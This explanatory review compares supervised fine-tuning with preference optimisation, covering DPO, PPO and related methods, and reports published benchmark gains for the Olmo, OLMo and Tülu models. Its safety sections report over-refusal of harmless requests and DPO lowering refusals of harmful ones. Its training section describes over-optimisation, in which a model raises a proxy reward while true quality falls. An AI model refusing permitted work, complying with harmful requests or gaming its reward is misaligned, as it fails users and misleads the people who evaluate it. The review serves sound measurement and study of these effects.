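# How much preference optimisation adds to supervised fine-tuning, and why the gains are often modest

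## What do supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation train a model to do?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

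Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much preference optimisation adds to SFT. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that it rarely changed the values models had learned to express during SFT, while *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports large improvements in the quality of chat answers. Both findings can be true because they concern different measures, and because the two stages have different objectives that can teach different things.

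### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Pretraining fits these probabilities to trillions of tokens of existing text. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant because, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out, predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, and its training method became the template for the field.

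The recipe starts with demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and used a set of about 13,000 training prompts to fine-tune its GPT-3 model. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the answer has probability 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. Raise the answer's probability to 0.9 and the loss falls to about 0.1.

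No other answer appears in that formula. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising one answer's probability leaves less for all the others combined, but the loss is the same whether that probability comes from bad answers or from good ones that no contractor wrote. The loss also doesn't stop individual bad answers from becoming more probable. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on a dataset of compared dialogue answers, using only the preferred answer from each pair. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. This is probably because good and bad replies in a dialogue share most of their style and subject, so training on one carries over to the other. The experiment used one small model, but the loss has no penalty for bad answers at any model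 size.

Imitation can pass on a preference indirectly if whoever assembles the examples leaves out the bad ones, but it doesn't show the model that one answer is worse than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example that a model should know about a misconception half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Imitation is also harder to use for qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that these rarely come down to a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

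### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator chose the second answer. It is more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences mattered.

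Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Many newer datasets use no human annotators. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that most of the recent preference training of the direct kind described below relies on labels from a strong language model.

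Since annotators disagree, the usual approach treats each label as the outcome of a chance event. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each answer a score, or reward, r. The probability that answer A beats answer B then depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward does not change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only relative to the reward of another answer to the same prompt. The model also assumes that a single score per answer can account for people's choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores will fit.

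To obtain the rewards, developers train a second network, the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed its final layer and trained it to output one number for a prompt and an answer. For each pair the loss is

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

with A the chosen answer and B the rejected one. The loss is small when the reward model gives the chosen answer a clear lead. In a test of how well this carries over to new people, their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors held out of training 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, so there was probably little left to gain from a better fit to these labels.

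### Optimising against the reward

The next step trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the answers the model generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT checkpoint (the model as saved after SFT). KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over answers sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models are identical, and grows as the trained model favours answers that were improbable under the reference. The setting β controls how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further from it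 to increase reward.

Developers have commonly pursued this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model repeatedly answers sampled prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts β times the answer's log-ratio from its score. An update then makes answers with high net scores more probable and those with low net scores less probable. PPO limits the size of each update to keep training stable. The prompts need no labels at this stage, and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them. This is online training because the answers come from the model as it changes, whereas offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand.

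The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. It was trained on a limited set of answers and can give high scores to strange text that no annotator would like. Training too hard against it can raise the score while the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, included the β · KL term to keep the model from moving too far. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

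### DPO and its relatives

The PPO recipe takes a lot of compute because it involves training several models and generating text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

The method rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any given reward. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward of an answer through the model itself: it is β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preference pair:

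DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) )

The first log-ratio measures how much more probable the chosen answer A has become since the start of training. The second measures the same for the rejected answer B. Their difference is the margin, and β scales it. The sigmoid converts the scaled margin into the probability that A is preferred to B, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

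When training begins, the model and the reference are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, regardless of the answers' quality. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the implied probability that A wins rises only from 50% to 53%. To reach 90%, the odds of A against B would have to rise by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, over 200 tokens this comes to a change of about 12% per token.

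Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A pair gets more weight the more the model's implied ranking contradicts the label, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute little. The loss depends only on this margin, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

Many variants of DPO exist. Four of them recur in comparisons:

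- IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, aims for a fixed margin, so that a pair with a one-sided label cannot push the margin up without limit.
- KTO needs no pairs: Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, adds a penalty for favouring the rejected answer to the SFT loss itself, which merges the two stages and needs no reference model.
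- SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, also drops the reference model; it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen answer to lead by a set margin.

### The order of the stages

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so they provide an unusually detailed example of a current pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes four main steps for the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

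| Stage | Training material | What the objective favours | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text, code and scientific papers | The actual next token | About 6 trillion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | The example answer | About 2.3 million examples |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Preference pairs | A wider margin between chosen and rejected | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, many with checkable answers | Answers that pass the check | About 100,000 prompts |

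The last row is mostly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. RLVR uses no preference pairs, so its effects do not count here as effects of preference optimisation. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, because Olmo 3's final stage also covers general chat, where the reward comes from a language model acting as judge.

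Some models skip SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, six of which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a good enough pretrained model could go straight to KTO with no loss of quality, whereas DPO always needed SFT for its best results. The final stage of the Olmo 3 Think model also ran without a KL penalty, so not every later stage explicitly keeps the model close to a reference model.

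Preference training usually starts from an SFT checkpoint because it needs sensible answers to compare. A raw pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, and ranking such continuations would teach it little about how to help a user.

The SFT model is the reference because the evidence about preferences is most reliable for answers similar to its own. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were between answers from SFT models, so the reward model had mostly seen text of that kind. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL term partly as a way to keep the model producing answers that the reward model can score accurately. For the same reason, when they use DPO on preference pairs from another model whose SFT checkpoint is unavailable, they first fine-tune on the chosen answers so that the reference resembles the data.

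Preference optimisation is therefore designed to correct the SFT model. The PPO objective penalises any departure from that model, and DPO includes the same penalty through β. A small effect would be unsurprising if the penalty were strong, but only experiments can show whether it holds the model back.

### Three kinds of alignment benchmark

Papers on these methods speak of "alignment" as if it were one quantity. Their tests measure at least three.

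The most common kind of test measures the quality of chat answers, as rated by a judge. The usual result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Meng and colleagues use three popular tests with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. It also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard similarly compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, who compared each model's answers with those of the team's largest SFT model.

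Safety tests are narrower and need to measure both harmful compliance, where the model carries out a request it should decline, and over-refusal, where it declines a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second, so either result means little alone. Harm is also hard to label. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about more specific signs, such as violent content or the denigration of a protected group.

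A third kind of test measures which values or opinions a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues built one from 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. A typical question is whether a country should stop immigration. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o classifies each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, neutral or opposed. Averaging these classifications gives the model's stance on each topic as three probabilities. In a check of 100 answers, the classifications matched human judgement 92% of the time. Because such a test has no correct score, it can show that training moved a model towards neutrality on a topic like immigration, but not that the move was an improvement.

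Preference training can only teach what the labels reward, so a model may improve on one kind of test without improving on another. During InstructGPT's training, contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness. A model trained this way could improve a great deal by the training standard but much less by the evaluation standard.

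On any of these tests, the gain over SFT is the difference in score between a model's checkpoints just before and just after the preference stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think 7B scored 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT, 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after reinforcement learning. Its gain over SFT is therefore 6.7 points, which excludes the 1.5 points that reinforcement learning added. On the developers' combined safety score, DPO raised the same model from 65.8 to 67.7, a gain of 1.9 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.0 to reach 70.7.

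This definition excludes some well-known results. Ouyang and colleagues report that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but GPT-3 had been through neither stage, so the 85% includes any improvement from fine-tuning on demonstrations. On a test of expressed values, the same subtraction gives a shift towards support, neutrality or opposition. Calling that shift a gain requires a judgement about which values the model should express.

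## How much does preference optimisation add after supervised fine-tuning?

Preference optimisation usually adds a lot on tests of chat quality, a varying amount on maths and coding, and little or nothing on safety. The best evidence comes from three families of open models, Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, because their developers published scores from before and after the preference stage. Most developers report only on the finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced which ability. However, all three families come from the Allen Institute for AI and use DPO, so they are closer to repeated runs of one evolving recipe than to independent tests.

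### A reasoning model, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for Olmo 3 Think 7B, each an average of three runs:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | +6.7 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | +1.9 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | −2.0 |
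| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | +7.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | +5.1 |
| Maths (MATH) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | −2.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | −0.1 |

After SFT, DPO produced most of the model's gain on chat and nearly all of its gain on coding, but less than half of its gain on safety. DPO slightly lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. The score then rose 12.3 points during reinforcement learning, which directly rewarded the model for obeying such constraints. On IFBench, a newer test of the same skill, the score fell from 30.0 after SFT to 28.3 after DPO, then rose to 41.6 by the end of training.

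Most of these differences are too large to be testing noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran their tests three times on each of 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval and 0.3 for MATH. At that level of noise, the difference between two three-run averages on AlpacaEval has an uncertainty of about 1 point. The 6.7-point gain from DPO is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but the further 1.5 points from reinforcement learning could be. The losses on IFEval and MATH are probably real. These figures don't include variation between training runs, which the developers could have measured only by repeating the DPO stage several times.

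The 32-billion-parameter Think model shows much the same pattern at the DPO stage. Its chat score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 and its coding score from 75.8 to 81.9, but its safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6, although another table in the same report shows a smaller fall, from 83.7 to 82.3.

Reinforcement learning later erased this model's chat gain from DPO. After 750 steps, its chat score had fallen to 74.2. The developers later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 69.1 on chat, the same as after SFT. The longer run also raised safety to 83.6 and IFEval to 93.8. Nearly all of the final model's safety gain therefore came from reinforcement learning.

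Does DPO matter at all if reinforcement learning follows? Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by running 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint and, separately, from the DPO checkpoint. They give averages over ten tests, mostly of reasoning, knowledge and code:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
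| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so DPO and reinforcement learning mostly taught the model different things. Each average comes from one evaluation run, so I would not draw conclusions from the difference between 2.6 and 2.2.

The model that skipped DPO never caught up with the one trained with it on tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as AlpacaEval. The two models finished with similar scores on OMEGA, a maths test that reinforcement learning targeted directly.

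### Models that answer directly

Reasoning models are a recent and unusual case, so this comparison leaves them out. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT, DPO and then RLVR to Llama 3.1 models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first. OLMo 2 used a similar recipe, and Ettinger and colleagues trained an Instruct version of Olmo 3 to give short, direct answers. The table shows these nine models' scores just before and just after DPO.

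| Model | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 | 93.1 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 81.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 | 87.7 → 85.5 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 → 9.5 | 93.2 → 89.9 | 50.5 → 67.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.2 → 27.9 | 94.6 → 93.7 | 66.9 → 73.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 11.5 → 38.3 | 94.3 → 90.3 | 68.6 → 80.2 |
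| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 → 44.1 | 93.8 → 91.9 | 72.4 → 83.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 87.7 → 87.3 |

The chat models gained much more than the Think models. Every chat model except the smallest gained between 17 and 28 points. The Olmo 3 scores come from a different judge, GPT-4.1, so they are not on the same scale as the others, and even a length-controlled score may not remove all of a judge's bias toward long answers. Within Olmo 3, where the judge is the same, the Think 7B model started at 43.9 and gained 6.7 points, while the 32B Instruct model started at 42.2 and gained 27.5, so a higher starting score alone does not explain the Think model's smaller gain.

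The preference training itself differed. The Instruct pairs included answers that GPT-4.1 had ranked for general quality, whereas the Think pairs contrasted answers from a strong and a weak reasoning model. The developers also trained 7B Think with a learning rate (the size of each update) less than a tenth of that for 7B Instruct. Either difference could explain the smaller gain, and no published comparison separates their effects.

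Safety fell in eight of the nine models, but the averages obscure how substantially DPO changed when some models refuse. A safety test should count both answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. WildJailbreak, one of the six tests, includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. After DPO, the 32B Instruct model refused 51.5% of the harmful requests, down from 83.5%, but it answered 99.6% of the harmless ones, up from 86.9%. The 7B Instruct model also refused fewer harmful requests (72.5%, down from 80.9%) and answered more harmless ones (96.4%, up from 88.1%). Its average safety score barely changed because these two effects offset each other and because it improved on HarmBench, a set of more direct harmful requests.

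How much DPO improves instruction following depends strongly on the model's score after SFT. Of the eleven models, including the two Think models, every one that scored below 75 on IFEval at that stage gained at least 6 points from DPO, and none that scored above 75 gained more than 2.6. The higher-scoring models still had room to improve, since reinforcement learning took Olmo 3 Think 7B from 75.9 to 88.2, but training on the preference pairs did little to raise their scores.

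Outside chat, the clearest gain on a measure of alignment is in truthfulness. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. DPO raised the scores of all six Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models tested on it, by between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Their scores on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about less well-known subjects, rose by at most 1 point and fell by at most 2.3. This suggests that DPO made the models favour true answers over familiar false ones, a kind of distinction that imitation alone does not make explicit, rather than teaching them many new facts.

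Maths scores often rose too, by more than one might expect from training on preferences. Tülu 3 8B gained 10.5 points on MATH from DPO and only 1.7 from RLVR, even though RLVR trained it directly on problems of this type. The 405B model's score fell 3.5 points after DPO, then rose 7.4 after RLVR. Both Olmo 3 Instruct models gained more than 12 points on MATH, and the 7B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 7.2 to 20.4.

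DPO may have produced some of these Instruct gains by restoring ability that training on short answers had suppressed. The developers began Instruct training from the Think SFT checkpoint, which scored 57.6 on the same competition when it could reason at length. DPO may also have taught the model to write out more of its working. Ettinger and colleagues found that limiting answer length during DPO lowered scores on AIME and MATH, although they preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves.

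Reinforcement learning after DPO changed the chat scores of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models by at most 2 points. The 32B Instruct model's score fell more, from 69.7 to 59.8, but the model kept 17.6 of the 27.5 points it had gained from DPO. The whole DPO gain disappeared in Olmo 3.1 Think, but this is so far an exception, and it followed a much longer run of reinforcement learning.

### Earlier gains and weaker baselines

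Some of the results that first made preference optimisation popular were even larger. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned the models on users' summaries of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them and optimised the models against it with PPO.

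In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with preference training to those written by users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large with SFT alone to the users' summaries 43% of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, judges gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the summaries after preference training and 20% after SFT. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which the researchers estimate accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at that size.

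The SFT model imitated its examples well, but the examples were poor. Judges gave full marks to only 23% of the Reddit users' own summaries and 20% of the model's, so the model had little left to gain from imitation. Preference training could improve it further because the people comparing summaries could recognise a better one than the average Reddit user had written.

InstructGPT started from more careful demonstrations. Labellers preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that figure also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Open models of 2023, such as Zephyr and Tülu 2, used simpler and cheaper recipes. Lambert and colleagues describe them as strong on chat tests but behind on maths and precise instruction following, which again suggests that a high chat score is weak evidence of other abilities.

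SFT has since become much stronger. Lambert and colleagues used about 939,000 prompts to train Tülu 3 and took many of the answers from models such as GPT-4o. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers used 2.3 million examples, with reasoning from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and discarded many answers that failed automatic checks. The models that supplied these answers had generally been through preference training, so a model that imitates them can acquire some of the benefits of that training during SFT. This probably leaves less for a later preference stage to add. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tülu 3 still gained about 20 points on chat from preference training after SFT on data of this kind.

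### How much of the gain carries over to a new domain?

A gain is less useful if it appears only on material like the training pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found encouraging evidence that gains can transfer. At similar summary lengths, their Reddit-trained model summarised news articles nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, returned to the question with newer models. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, so that no earlier post-training would affect the results. They trained on preferences from one domain and tested in that domain and another:

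- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected
- from questions about engineering to questions about cooking
- from requests involving cybercrime to requests involving violence

For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano judged whether the model's output was better than a human-written reference. On a sample of the questions, its judgements matched those of human annotators 62–80% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. For safety, the measure was how many answers an automatic moderation system did not flag as unsafe.

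DPO raised the win rate of Llama's summaries of Reddit posts from 59.6% after SFT to 89.9%. On news articles the win rate rose from 36.1% to 58.1%, a gain of 22 points compared with 30 on Reddit, although the model had seen no news summaries in either training stage. The gap between the two domains therefore grew from 23.5 to 31.8 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this that DPO specialises too heavily in the domain of its training data, but the gap grew only because the model improved even more on Reddit than on news.

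The amount that carried over depended heavily on what came before DPO. Karouzos and colleagues varied the SFT data, and in some runs replaced the human labels with synthetic pairs, in which a larger model's summary was the chosen answer and the original human summary the rejected one. These are Llama's win rates before and after DPO:

| SFT data | Preference pairs | Reddit posts | News articles |
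|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, human labels | 59.6 → 89.9 | 36.1 → 58.1 |
| News | Reddit, human labels | 66.2 → 67.8 | 54.9 → 56.8 |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit, human labels | 67.2 → 91.9 | 56.4 → 65.6 |
| Reddit, by a larger model | Reddit, synthetic | 72.4 → 90.5 | 44.2 → 62.9 |
| News, by a larger model | News, synthetic | 95.7 → 95.8 | 83.4 → 78.5 |

On news articles, DPO helped most where SFT had prepared the model worst, and it did harm after SFT on good synthetic news summaries. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, with no preference training, reached 57.3% on news, almost as high as the 58.1% from SFT and DPO on Reddit data. A developer with ordinary examples from the new domain might therefore do nearly as well, at least in that domain, by adding them to SFT instead of using DPO.

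The reinforcement learning results are puzzling. After SFT on Reddit, PPO reached 59.7% on news and GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 58.8%, both close to DPO's result. On Reddit, however, PPO fell to 44.3%, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to unstable training, and GRPO rose only to 62.6%. Evidently, a method could do well on news without doing well on Reddit. Perhaps some of the improvement on news came from moving the model away from habits it had picked up from Reddit users' summaries, which any of the three methods could do.

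Preference optimisation added little or nothing on the other two tasks. On cooking questions, DPO on engineering preferences raised Llama's win rate from 60.1% to 61.5%. When the judge penalised answers written in the style of an engineer, the win rate rose from 57.1% to 57.6%. On safety, after GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime, Llama gave safe answers to 39.5% of the violent requests, no better than the 39–42% that Karouzos and colleagues report for SFT on cybercrime alone.

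DPO could also undo some of the safety training. Olmo 3 7B, trained on a larger model's safe answers, responded safely to 95.6% of violent requests after SFT but only 63.1% after DPO. With KTO and ORPO on the same synthetic data, the rate stayed above 95%. The study tested only one direction of transfer for each task and no model above 8 billion parameters, so we can't infer from these figures how often such effects occur.

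### Gains by kind of benchmark

The table below gives the change from SFT to DPO for the eleven models with published checkpoints. Each range covers the sizes within a model family, and all figures are in points.

| Kind of benchmark | Olmo 3 Think (2 models) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2 models) | Tülu 3 (3 models) | OLMo 2 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | +6.7 to +9.5 | +21.5 to +27.5 | +19.4 to +23.3 | +7.1 to +27.2 |
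| Safety (six-test average) | +0.5 to +1.9 | −3.2 to +0.4 | −5.9 to −2.2 | −4.0 to −0.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Not reported | Not reported | +9.3 to +12.2 (2 models) | +4.3 to +12.2 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | −3.3 to −2.0 | −0.4 to +0.3 | +0.5 to +8.3 | +6.1 to +16.6 |
| Maths (MATH) | −2.0 to +0.3 | +12.2 to +14.5 | −3.5 to +10.5 | +0.9 to +10.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | +1.6 to +3.2 | +3.1 to +4.9 | −2.8 to +1.1 | Not reported |
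| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.1 | +2.0 to +2.9 | +2.2 to +4.4 | −0.3 to +3.5 |

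## Are the baselines and benchmarks fair?

The gains reported for Olmo 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 compare each model just before and just after preference training, and the largest gains depend on another language model to judge the answers. The before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the value of preference optimisation. A model may improve in the preference stage only because it has seen more good answers, which further SFT could also have provided, or it may barely improve because its SFT answers already reflected someone's preferences. A judge model that favours long or neatly formatted answers can also raise a win rate when the substance has not improved.

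### Three versions of "SFT alone"

"Better than SFT" can mean at least three things, depending on the comparison model:

- The starting checkpoint is the model as it stood when preference training began. The difference in score is the effect of the whole stage, including any benefit from new prompts and better answers.
- SFT continued on the chosen answers keeps the same prompts and the same good answers but leaves out the rejected ones. The difference comes from the contrast between answers and from the preference objective.
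- SFT on the same annotation budget puts the money into more demonstrations. The difference tells a developer which kind of data is the better purchase.

Suppose a model wins 30% of comparisons after SFT, 45% after further SFT on the chosen answers, and 50% if it trains with DPO on the full pairs instead. DPO has added 20 points over the original SFT model, but 5 over the model with further SFT. The published before-and-after scores for the Olmo, OLMo and Tülu models all measure the gain over the original SFT model.

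### What do the rejected answers add?

An early test of the second kind comes from Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, a study of safety in six languages. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model that could already follow instructions. They assembled about 35,000 pairs, mostly from larger models' answers, and had GPT-4 choose the better answer in each. About 15% of the prompts asked for something harmful. The researchers then trained on these pairs in three ways:

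| Training | Win rate against the original model | Harmful answers, rated by GPT-4 | Harmful answers, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 67.4% | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DPO from the original model | 48% | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 71% | 14.4% | 30.5% |

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers. Adding DPO raised the win rate by 3.6 points, on a test of only 200 questions translated into each language. It did not make the model safer. On a larger set of harmful prompts, SFT alone cut harmful answers by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. People found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did but ranked the four models in the same order.

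The ranking depended on the data. When the safety examples covered only harms specific to one culture or region, 7.6% of answers to such prompts were harmful after SFT followed by DPO, compared with 10.9% after SFT alone.

DPO did worst when it started from the original model, probably because the answers in the preference pairs came from other models and the original model would rarely have written either one. Widening the margin between two improbable answers may have little effect on the answers the model gives.

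SFT on the chosen answers already uses preference data, since GPT-4's labels determined which answers the model would imitate. Aakanksha and colleagues also tried SFT on an answer picked at random from each pair, and found that using the preferred answer instead improved safety by 7.4%. SFT on the preferred answers therefore already captures part of the labels' benefit, and comparing it with DPO measures only the rest.

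These results come from one older model and one set of preference pairs. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that continued SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse, so imitation is not always a strong alternative to preference optimisation.

### What if the budget is fixed?

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, made the third comparison. They asked how a developer with a fixed amount of annotation should divide it between demonstrations and preference pairs. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, mainly on the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and took four tasks one at a time:

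- summarising Reddit posts, scored by win rate against the users' own summaries
- giving helpful answers, scored by win rate against reference answers
- following precise instructions, scored on IFEval
- solving grade-school maths problems, scored on the GSM8K test

Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples. For each budget, the researchers gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of it to SFT and used the rest for DPO.

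With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, the best results came from a mixture, often with three preference pairs for every demonstration. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Skipping SFT entirely usually gave worse results, especially in maths. The pretrained model tended to give an answer without working, and DPO alone did not reliably teach it the step-by-step format. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO improved results on GSM8K and similar tests by 15–20%. DPO then started from a reference model that already wrote solutions in roughly the right form.

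Counting examples assumes that a demonstration and a preference label cost the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce maths data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. Published estimates for human work are proportionally closer, at $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a label. Preference pairs remained the better use of a larger budget under most of the price ratios the researchers simulated, but not when demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

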